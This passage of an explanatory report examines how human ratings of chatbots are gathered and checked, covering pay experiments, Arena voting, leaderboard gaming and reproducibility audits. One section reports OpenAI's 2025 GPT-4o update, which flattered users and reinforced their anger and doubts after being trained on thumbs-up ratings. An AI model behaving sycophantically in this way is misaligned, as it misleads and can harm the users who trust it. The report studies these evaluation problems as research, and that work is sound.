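| Same choice when a pair is repeated | usually | half the time | usually |

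Gold items, which have known correct answers, work best for detecting bad raters. A pass mark of 15 out of 20 would admit 2% of random choosers and 91% of honest raters. Repeated items catch random choosing but miss a person who always picks the worst answer, because that person is consistent. An attention check may miss them too, since they have to read the answers to find the worst one. The Dawid–Skene model can use such a person's labels by reversing them, provided there are enough honest raters and the person sticks to one habit. This contractor doesn't meet the second condition, because they sometimes choose at random and sometimes pick the worst answer. They could also escape detection by rating honestly whenever they recognised a gold item.

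Requiring raters to give reasons makes lazy sabotage harder. *Are LLMs Better than Reported* (2024) required crowdworkers to explain each label briefly, and a person read every submission. The researchers rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49%), often because the explanation was meaningless or plainly copied. All the workers had approval ratings of at least 97%, so a good record on the platform was little protection against bad work. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, and rejected ones took about 1 minute 40 seconds, judging from the figures. Project Lily's raters also have to critique the answers, so reviewers have more to read than the choice itself. However, a rater can have a chatbot write a convincing reason for choosing the worse answer.

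### What happens when researchers change the pay

The survey cannot show whether better pay would improve labels, because raters with different employers also have different tasks, skills and instructions. Experiments that randomly assign people different payments can show whether it does. Most of these experiments used short tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In an influential 2009 study, Mason and Watts found in two experiments that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than those who earned less. People with a quota, who were paid for completing a set amount, did better work for less money than people on a comparable piece rate, who were paid for each unit. This is a point against paying raters by the task, which rewards them for rushing.

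Ho, Suri and colleagues found that pay could improve quality too (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015). They paid 1,000 people a base of $0.50 each to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered none. People who got the extra dollar regardless of performance also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.97 under the conditional bonus.

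Fear of having work rejected mattered about as much as money. Among people with no bonus, those guaranteed payment for finding a single mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those told nothing about the standard for payment. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers try harder when they think poor work may go unpaid. This could also explain Mason and Watts's earlier result, because their extra instructions may have told people how much effort was enough.

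Unclear standards may therefore increase effort, at least for the few minutes that such a task takes. The raters in the survey have worked under such standards for much longer, with a median of a year at their current employer, and some had been suspended without learning why. The experiment can't show whether these raters work harder, give up or learn to imitate the reviewer.

Ho and colleagues tried the bonus on four tasks, and it helped with only some of them. They also checked whether people without a bonus did better when they took longer.

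| Task | People | More time, better work? | Effect of a possible $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | yes | 1.3 more found out of 20 |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 | yes | more right answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | no | no significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | no | no significant effect |

The handwriting task was easy, and people got 95% of words right without a bonus. The speech task was hard, with 75% of words right, but a dollar bonus could not help people hear words they couldn't make out. Rating tasks probably also differ in how much extra effort helps. A bonus might persuade a rater to look up the dose of paracetamol, but the rater can't learn organic chemistry during the task. Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap pilot, in which a researcher pays everyone the same and checks whether those who take longer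 do better. But slower workers may also be more careful people, so the pilot is only a guide.

The size of the bonus matters up to a point. Ho and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus of 5 cents, while an extra dollar led people to find 1.4 more mistakes. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. But as Ho and colleagues point out, every bonus in that experiment was at least four times the base payment, and no group worked without one. When people did two tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. A supplier that cuts its rates during a project may therefore get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

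*Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu, 2016) tested different plain-English descriptions of a bonus on people labelling emotions. One description, based on a peer-prediction rule, improved performance on difficult items but not on easy ones. These preliminary results agree with the handwriting result that incentives do little where people already do well.

### Clearer rules and less time

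Better instructions may improve annotators' work more than a bonus does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free. One group received detailed rules, such as a requirement that ramps have a handrail. Another received incomplete rules, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half the people could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were right.

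| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

The detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points and the bonus raised it by 2, although the bonus added more time than the rules did. Accuracy with the incomplete rules was only 76.8%, so a few more words of guidance were not enough. Accuracy was highest, at 86.7%, when detailed rules were combined with a bonus.

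The comparison is biased towards the detailed rules because one of the researchers used them to create the answer key. Someone given the general standard was marked wrong if they accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail, though a wheelchair user might have managed it easily. The experiment therefore shows that clear rules help people apply a company's definition, but not whether the definition is good, which is usually the harder question for a chatbot's answers.

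Researchers have tested time limits less on work that resembles rating. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 30 people a tenth of a second, one second or two and a half seconds to look at photographs of dogs and choose each dog's breed. The limit mattered less as it got longer, and combining several people's labels preserved quality and identified the photographs that needed more time. Participants seemed to prefer the shorter limits. The researchers recommend time limits as a way to make flat payments fairer, since everyone works for about as long.

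That is sensible for photographs of dogs, which people can recognise at a glance, but not for a 500-word answer with one wrong number in it. Pang and colleagues' readers of long stories did far worse under a tight time limit. Lim and colleagues also cite a study in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure. Halving the time for a rating task might therefore do no harm if most raters had time to spare, and a lot of harm if they did not.

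### Who takes the work and who stays

Pay also affects who does the rating. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes the "reservation wage", the lowest pay for which someone will accept a task. As pay falls, more people drop out, and those with better alternatives are likely to go first. The paper also cites a finding that bonuses mainly improve the work of moderately engaged people and have little effect on the very engaged or the unengaged. A supplier with many unengaged raters might gain more from replacing them than from offering them bonuses.

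Ho and colleagues deliberately kept pay from affecting who joined their image experiment. They recruited people first and assigned the payments afterwards, because otherwise most workers would have chosen the better-paid version. About equal numbers in each group finished the task. This design suits measuring effort, but it leaves out any benefit of attracting better raters, so it may understate how much a supplier would gain by paying more. An experiment lasting a few minutes also can't show which raters would still be working for the supplier after six months.

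Quality can decline even when the same people stay. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three native speakers of Setswana who judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 overall but fell by more than 0.32 between batches as the project went on. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they had stopped reading closely. Speed had no meaningful connection with agreement, so a supplier that monitored only speed would have missed the decline.

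Agreement among the three annotators was 0.98 on tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers treat closeness in time as the best predictor of agreement. Labelling close together in time could also mean that the annotators sometimes worked together, in which case the 0.98 partly reflects shared judgments. The study had only three annotators and no experiment, so the cause is uncertain.

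### What rests on testimony alone

The experiments support a few links between working conditions and labels. Pay can improve work on tasks where effort makes a difference, the possibility of having work rejected makes people try harder, and detailed rules make people apply a definition more consistently. The link between short deadlines and bad ratings of long answers is plausible and has some support from reading studies, but the only evidence about the suppliers' own timers is what raters say. Raters' accounts are also the only evidence for the effects of unpaid waiting, night work, suspensions and the rule against skipping specialist prompts.

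This testimony deserves some weight because raters know best when they have submitted a label without checking it. But raters would also benefit from longer deadlines and better pay, and suppliers have an interest in denying that the deadlines do harm.

A supplier could test fairly easily whether a shorter deadline lowers accuracy by randomly giving raters 15 or 30 minutes and inserting gold items that contain a known error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 80%, it would need about 1,450 gold labels in each group. That would take 2,900 people if each rated one gold item, and some of OpenAI's projects have more than ten thousand. The supplier should also count the items that raters skip and the people who quit, because otherwise a deadline that drives away careful raters could look harmless.

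## Ratings by unpaid people

Developers pay no wages for much of the rating of language models. Visitors to a voting website compare answers out of curiosity, ChatGPT users press a thumbs-up button, and researchers label data for their own papers. No supplier times their work, but nobody can require a voter to check a fact, such as the dose of paracetamol.

### Voting on Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Visitors get free access to many models and write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, while a contractor on Project Lily has to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. But they get no reward for voting carefully. Arena lets people vote as often as they like and counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names.

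The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 100 means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 means winning 52%. The calculation can compare two models that were never paired by using the opponents they share. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. In an even contest, 1,000 votes give a margin of error of about ±22 points, and narrowing it to ±5 takes more than 18,000 votes.

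*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the founders of the site, compares its voters with experts. The experts, Berkeley graduate students, judged a sample of the same pairs of answers and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the voters on 72 to 83% of pairs, and with each other on 79 to 90%. This is a good result for unpaid strangers, but the pairs compared GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, and agreement is probably lower when models are closely matched.

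Surge AI, which sells ratings by paid people, was much more critical, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 votes it examined. If neither Surge nor the voters could choose a tie, random votes would have agreed with Surge slightly more often. Surge has a commercial interest in the result, and its figure is so far from the students' that the two samples are very unlikely to have been similar.

### Careless and hostile votes

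Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much bad votes affect rankings by altering a public set of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models. In one test, they replaced some votes with random ones, like those bored visitors might cast. In another, they changed votes to always favour a chosen model. The table shows three models' ranks.

| Model | Original votes | 10% random | 10% hostile |
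|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes do less harm than the five-place moves suggest. If a tenth of voters choose at random, a model that would have won 60% of its votes wins 59%, and one that would have won 40% wins 41%. With enough votes, the order hardly changes. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so chance could easily change their ranks. One model fell two places with 1% hostile votes, even though the altered votes favoured it.

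Hostile votes all push in the same direction, so collecting more votes doesn't reduce their effect if the hostile share stays the same. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand such votes could alter the ranking in an offline copy of the site. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on defences that make such manipulation substantially more expensive.

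Careless voters are hard to filter out because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. They had clear criteria and unlimited time, yet their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged only from about −0.12 to 0.27. A filter that removes voters who disagree with others could have removed any of them. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of models instead, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which model is better.

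### Two votes that changed the leader

A ranking can also be fragile when nobody has tampered with it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores.

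Removing just two votes from a historical set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. In both, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place.

This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the two votes for their effect. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result shows that the two versions were practically tied, not that the votes were bad. Removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the leader in a ranking of basketball teams, which involves no raters.

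On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with expert raters, 92 of 3,355 votes had to be removed to change the leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that the ranking was this stable because the raters were experts and the questions were carefully designed. The raters' expertise is probably not the main reason, since the ranking was also fairly stable when a language model judged the answers (40 of 2,400 votes had to be removed). MT-Bench compares only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead of the others.

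### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most serious criticism concerns the companies that enter models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. A company can test many variants this way, release the best-scoring one and keep the other scores private. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

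To measure how much a company gains by publishing only its highest score, researchers entered the same model in Arena twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct but does not answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

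If a company tests 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of ±22 points, the highest score will be about 22 points too high on average. Arena estimates a smaller gain from luck, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it fades if new votes keep arriving.

Real variants also differ from one another. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable only if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful, which it may not be, because style affects votes.

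The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). They added the publicly released version separately and changed their rules. Willison objected that their first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not address the paper's central point, the unpublished scores.

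Part of the dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the voting data. Arena answered that the share for open models was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues also estimated that another 29.7% went to open-weight models, which anyone can download although their makers have not released everything used to build them. The two shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

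Access to the data may matter too. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena rightly objected that a language model scores the answers on that test, so the result does not show how much human votes would change.

| Complaint | Reply in 2025 | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Companies test many variants and hide the lower scores | All companies may do this, and the gain is small | Still allowed, but the score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
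| 205 of 243 public models silently disappeared from voting | Arena will mark retired models | A public list records them |
| Large companies' models appear more often | Showing the best models more often improves the site for users | Chances are usually equal, with exceptions, and the calculation reweights votes |

The operators have accepted some of the criticism but not the main recommendation, which was to publish every score. They still give results for unreleased models only to the company concerned. But their policy now requires a company that wants a score listed at an early release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested.

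Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records better checks on votes. In July 2025 the site strengthened two filters. One catches repeated prompts and removes about 10% of votes, and the other catches prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity and removes less than 4%. Two months later the site began to exclude people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

In 2026 Arena turned a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both with extra terms in the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike corrections for headings or length, these two corrections are unlikely to remove credit for real quality.

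### Thumbs up from ChatGPT users

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes can also rate it, usually by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They know whether an answer pleased them but often don't know whether it was right. For example, a parent who receives the friendly answer with 600 milligrams of paracetamol may well press thumbs up.

Most users don't rate the answers they get, which makes the totals of thumbs up and thumbs down hard to interpret. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users like an answer and 300 dislike it. If 2% of those who like it and 10% of those who dislike it leave a rating, the developer sees 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, even though most users liked the answer.

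On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. It believed that this reward, together with changes involving memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of these changes, so user feedback probably contributed to the problem but was not proven to be the cause.

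Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

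The experts may have noticed more because they compared many conversations, while each user saw only their own. One compliment can seem deserved, but a tester who sees the model praise every idea will be suspicious. More users pressing the button would not have corrected this, because each would still have seen only their own conversations.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over qualitative concerns about behaviour even when user tests looked good. The last change is the most important because it lets a few experts overrule a favourable average result from users. OpenAI also promised an optional early testing phase, which brings in more unpaid raters, but people who volunteer for it may be more enthusiastic than ordinary users.

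### Authors, students and colleagues as raters

Researchers often label data themselves or ask students and colleagues to help. These raters understand the categories, can discuss difficult cases with each other and have a reason to be careful, since mistakes could embarrass them. But they also want the study to succeed, and a rater who helped design a system may recognise its answers and judge them generously without meaning to.

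*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well language models understand long United Nations reports in six languages. GPT-4 helped write the questions, and eight team members, all credited as authors, checked them against the reports. The project used no outside raters. Each checker worked about three hours a day for 30 days, for a combined total of about 720 hours. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey of American data workers, that work would have cost about $10,800. The paper does not say whether the checkers were also paid.

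Two checkers had to approve every item. Across five of the tasks, they accepted 2,100 of 3,286 candidates and rejected 36%. They rejected many of these to balance the set, for example to avoid too many sentences from one part of a report, and every task ended with exactly 420 items. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many errors the checkers caught.

The 12 models they tested came from other organisations, so they had no obvious reason to favour one. But they had an interest in finishing the benchmark, and a checker who found a fundamental flaw after 80 hours would have endangered their own publication.

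Independence is a bigger problem. The eight people settled disagreements through discussion, so one person's mistake could spread to the group. Team members also scored paragraphs that the models had written, and Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.871 between the human scores and those of LLM judges. The calculation appears to compare average scores on only five criteria, and if so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.99. Human evaluators had also checked the LLM judges' scores and reasons, so the team members may have already seen them when they gave their own scores.

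Expertise and effort do not guarantee agreement either. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) needed reference labels describing how 41 papers had used human raters. The twelve people who read the papers, including co-authors, were two professors, two postdoctoral researchers and eight students. They had run pilots and discussed the categories at length, yet their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.585. They then discussed their differences, and a third member of the same group decided the remaining cases.

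A student may find it hard to contradict a professor in such a discussion, although the study has no evidence that this happened. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that the work took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 for each of the 72 rating tasks the papers described. Universities pay for much of the "unpaid" rating in research through salaries and scholarships.

A team can limit the risks of using expert insiders without losing the advantages. Hiding which system wrote each answer makes favouritism harder, and recording every label before discussion shows how much the raters agreed on their own. Outsiders can also relabel a random sample. If they check 100 items and find no errors, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 3%, provided they would have noticed any errors.

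### Paid and unpaid raters on the same work

Few studies have compared paid and unpaid people on the same items. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) did so with a difficult astronomy task, looking for signs of planets in measurements of a star's brightness. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could perform about as well as volunteers, and the method of payment affected whether the workers favoured speed or accuracy. This is evidence against a general rule that either group is better. But the result may not apply to Arena, because volunteers who search for planets care about finding them, while a visitor to Arena may care only about getting an answer.

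Hosking and colleagues compared their own labels with those of paid crowdworkers. This was closer to ordinary rating work, but they also knew more about the task than the crowdworkers did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay. The comparison between Arena's voters and the Berkeley students has a similar limitation, since only the students had instructions to check facts. A fairer test would give paid and unpaid people the same instructions and enough time, then compare them on answers with known errors.

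## Whether published human evaluations can be checked and repeated

Suppose a paper reports that raters preferred model B's medical answers to model A's in 60% of comparisons. To judge that figure, a reader needs to know who the raters were, because pharmacists and students notice different errors. The reader also needs the instructions, to see what "preferred" meant, and details of training, pay and time limits, to see how much care the work allowed. The number of ratings per item and the agreement between raters show how noisy the 60% is. The rules for excluding raters show whether the researchers could have removed inconvenient results. With the individual labels, a reader can recalculate the result and look for problems the researchers missed, such as a rater who always chose the second answer.

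### What papers report about their raters

In June 2026, Kunilovskaya and colleagues published an audit of 2,667 tasks in which people had labelled data or rated model outputs. The tasks came from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues for language research. The team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to fill in a form with 26 categories for each paper. They tested the model on 72 tasks from 41 papers that they had coded by hand.

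Papers usually reported how raters were recruited (90.4% of tasks) and how many items were labelled (86.0%). Far fewer released usable guidelines (34.1%), gave the raters' language proficiency (24.0%) or mentioned any training (18.7%). By the audit's counts, about 60% of tasks had no agreement statistic, though some of these had only one rater.

The audit also counted 86.5% of tasks as reporting the raters' expertise, but this figure is too high because it includes the 40% of tasks that Gemini classed as needing no special knowledge. Only 47% reported an actual level of expertise.

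Throughout the period, studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets. They more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. This gap is serious because users of a dataset can at least inspect its labels, while readers of a model comparison may see only an average score. However, Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a team that doesn't mention training may still have trained its raters.

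### How far to trust the audit

The audit also relies on human labels, and its coders' average alpha of 0.585 was below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. But alpha varied widely by category. It was 0.909 for the rate of pay, 0.328 for whether the guidelines were usable and 0.194 for whether researchers had filtered the labels afterwards.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues partly attribute the low agreement between coders to papers describing their methods unclearly. This is plausible, since the coders agreed most on facts that papers state outright. But coders also had to judge whether someone could realistically repeat the work from the guidelines, and two careful people can disagree about that even when a paper is clear.

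Gemini's errors matter more for the published percentages than the coders' disagreements do. On guidelines, Gemini matched the coders' final labels in 72% of tasks. If all its mistakes went in one direction, the true share of tasks with usable guidelines could be as low as 6% or as high as 62%. If they went equally in both directions, the published figure of 34% would be right. On training, Gemini matched the final labels in 87.5% of tasks, so the true share should lie between 6% and 31%. The conclusion that papers rarely report training is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure for guidelines.

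Even these limits assume that Gemini did as well on the other papers as on the hand-coded ones, and the others may have been harder. The team left out 20 of the 61 papers it had chosen for hand-coding, because coders disagreed on how many tasks a paper contained or found more than three complicated tasks in it. Papers on open-ended generation, the topic closest to rating chatbots, made up 44% of the audit but only four of the 41 hand-coded papers.

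*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a separate audit of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had evaluated long generated texts. Only about half the papers included guidelines for the raters. This is more than the 34% in the other audit, probably because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, whether or not it was sufficient. Hardly any papers calculated in advance how many ratings they needed or reported statistical confidence, although James considers confidence intervals essential. The audit's coders agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, but the team measured agreement on only five papers.

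### Trying to repeat earlier studies

A stricter test of a published evaluation is to run it again. ReproHum, a British-funded project involving about 20 laboratories, set out to repeat earlier studies of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that few of the candidate studies were suitable for repeating.

| Stage | Papers left |
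|---|---|
| Found in a search of papers from 2018 to 2022 | 177 |
| Contained a suitable evaluation | 116 |
| Author replied to emails | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Team obtained every detail it needed | 15 |

The last 15 papers are 13% of the 116 suitable ones. The team had already left out evaluations that needed specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than $2,000 in rater payments, so the 13% applies to relatively cheap studies with ordinary raters. Fewer than 5% of the 116 had enough public information for someone to repeat them without the author's help. In 59 papers, even the number of raters was unclear.

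Many authors who replied could not help. Most often they had left the university where they did the work, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files. Some who worked at companies could not share information for business reasons.

The 13% partly reflects unanswered emails about 71 papers, whose authors may have had everything the team needed. It also doesn't show whether the original results were right. But an outsider who wants to check a study faces the same lack of replies.

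The team then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws, errors or software bugs in five of them. Belz and colleagues withheld the names of the papers to protect the researchers' reputations, so readers cannot judge how serious the flaws were. Because of these problems, the project decided to standardise each experiment first, correct it where necessary, and then have two laboratories run it.

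### Whether repeated studies agree

The project's later results are in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). For seven experiments, two ReproHum laboratories reported repeats in the same year. The table shows how many pairs of systems were ranked in the same order.

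| What raters judged | First repeat and original | Second repeat and original | The two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of generated text | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2022 study) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2021 study) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Coverage in fact-checking explanations | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
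| Fluency of scientific definitions | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of document summaries | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Both repeats confirmed the whole original order in three of the seven experiments. In two others, one repeat confirmed it and the other did not, so a single repeat would have been misleading. These experiments are a favourable sample, because their authors had kept detailed records and agreed to cooperate.

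A repeat can reverse the order of two systems even when the original study was sound. If the systems are equally good, this will happen half the time. In the last experiment, the systems' average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original and 1.49 and 1.46 in the second repeat, which is close to a tie.

Ties also explain the result for the fluency of generated text. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser ran the first of two repeats, *ReproHum #0927-03*, and could not reproduce the original results. Their raters called two texts equally fluent in about 20% of comparisons, while the original raters did so in about 37%. The original raters chose "equal" most often for two of the four pairs of systems, and those were the two pairs whose results neither repeat confirmed. Dinkar and colleagues did not have the original raters' individual responses, so they could not check whether a few people had supplied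 most of the ties.

However, individual responses are not always enough to reproduce published scores. Both laboratories that repeated the study of fact-checking explanations recalculated its scores from the original responses, but their results differed from the published figures and from each other. A team should therefore publish the code that turns labels into results along with the labels.

A repeated evaluation can also rank systems in the same order but give them different scores. The project measures changes in scores with a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their mean, corrected for the small number of studies. It treats values up to about 10 as good and those above about 30 as poor. One system that wrote questions and answers about children's stories scored 4.71 out of 5 for readability in the original study and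 3.85 in the repeat, which gives a coefficient of 26. All three sources of questions in that experiment scored lower the second time, but their order stayed the same. Readers can therefore trust the ranking more than the scores, and cannot reliably compare a score of 4.7 in one paper with 3.9 in another.

Across the 2023 to 2025 rounds, the coefficient averaged 16 when raters compared outputs and 23 when they scored them one at a time. It also tended to be lower with more raters and fewer possible answers, though one of the lowest values, 2.83, came from a study with three raters. These patterns come from 26 sets of studies that differed in many other ways.

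The two highest values came from tasks in which people counted things, such as facts that contradicted the source. This is partly because the same difference between studies gives a higher coefficient when the averages are low. If two studies find averages of 0.2 and 0.5 errors per text, the coefficient is about 85, but for averages of 4.2 and 4.5 it is about 7. Counts of rare errors will therefore look unreliable on this measure even when the studies differ by less than one error per text.

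The clearest failure involved the factual accuracy of scientific definitions, which two raters judged in each study. The table shows the share of definitions in which both raters found an error.

| System | Original | Repeat | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 25% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 85% |

The original study found large differences between the systems, and the repeat found almost none. Belz and colleagues had language models do the same task as a "sanity check" and concluded that the original was more likely to be right. They stress that this doesn't mean the repeat was careless, because two raters can easily be unusual. The models' results are useful evidence, but the models may make the same mistakes as the original raters, and two more experts with access to reference works would settle the question better. For the document summaries,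 the models gave average ranks of 1.33 and 1.35, which are too close to support either side.

### What AI companies disclose

Readers of a company's evaluation depend on what it chooses to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both published agreement rates in their 2022 research papers on learning from human feedback. But outsiders know about OpenAI's Project Lily from leaked documents, and about time limits on Google's projects largely from the raters. Research papers and commercial rating projects serve different purposes, so the comparison is uneven. Still, leaks and surveys can only describe working conditions, so the company itself would have to publish agreement rates and exclusions.

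System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, would be a sensible place for these details. If a card reports that people preferred the new model, it should also report how many people judged how many prompts, what they knew about the subject, how long they had and how often they agreed. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing gold items would make them useless, and publishing detailed instructions could help competitors. But neither reason applies to the number of raters or their agreement rate.

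### Which remedies would help

Checklists are the most common remedy for incomplete reporting. In 2022 the main language conferences began asking authors to complete one that covers data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported, and compared the trend before and after 2022. Scores were already rising before then. They showed only a small step up that year, not a clear jump, and then rose more slowly. The slowdown affected both dataset building and model evaluation, so the growing number of model evaluations doesn't explain it.

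| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | 20% | 40% |
| Whether raters were paid | 37% | 63% |
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| Rater training | 13% | 21% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% |
| Filtering of labels afterwards | 28% | 24% |

The checklist may still have helped. Comparing papers from before and after 2022 doesn't isolate its effect, because conferences introduced it gradually and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, already had a similar one. Its main weakness, according to Mei and colleagues, is that authors fill it in themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers. Conferences could ask for the page on which each detail appears and have a language model check that it is there. Gemini cost Kunilovskaya and colleagues about €4 per paper. Because of its error rate on guidelines, it should only flag possible gaps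 for a reviewer to judge.

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. A plan that names the main criterion, the number of raters and the rules for excluding people stops researchers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. That choice can mislead, because if two models are equally good and raters compare them on five unrelated criteria, there is a 23% chance that at least one criterion will show a statistically significant difference. Preregistration won't reveal a bug in the rating form or make the instructions clearer, so it would have prevented only some of the problems that ReproHum found.

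Releasing individual labels is more useful to outsiders, who can recalculate agreement, find careless raters and test other ways of combining the labels. The main risk is to raters' privacy. Kunilovskaya and colleagues praise a 2023 study of online attacks for describing its 14 annotators in detail, including their ages, genders and ethnicities. One was Javanese, one was Minang and one came from Flores. If the researchers attached such details to each person's labels, a colleague or employer could easily identify who had called which comment an attack.

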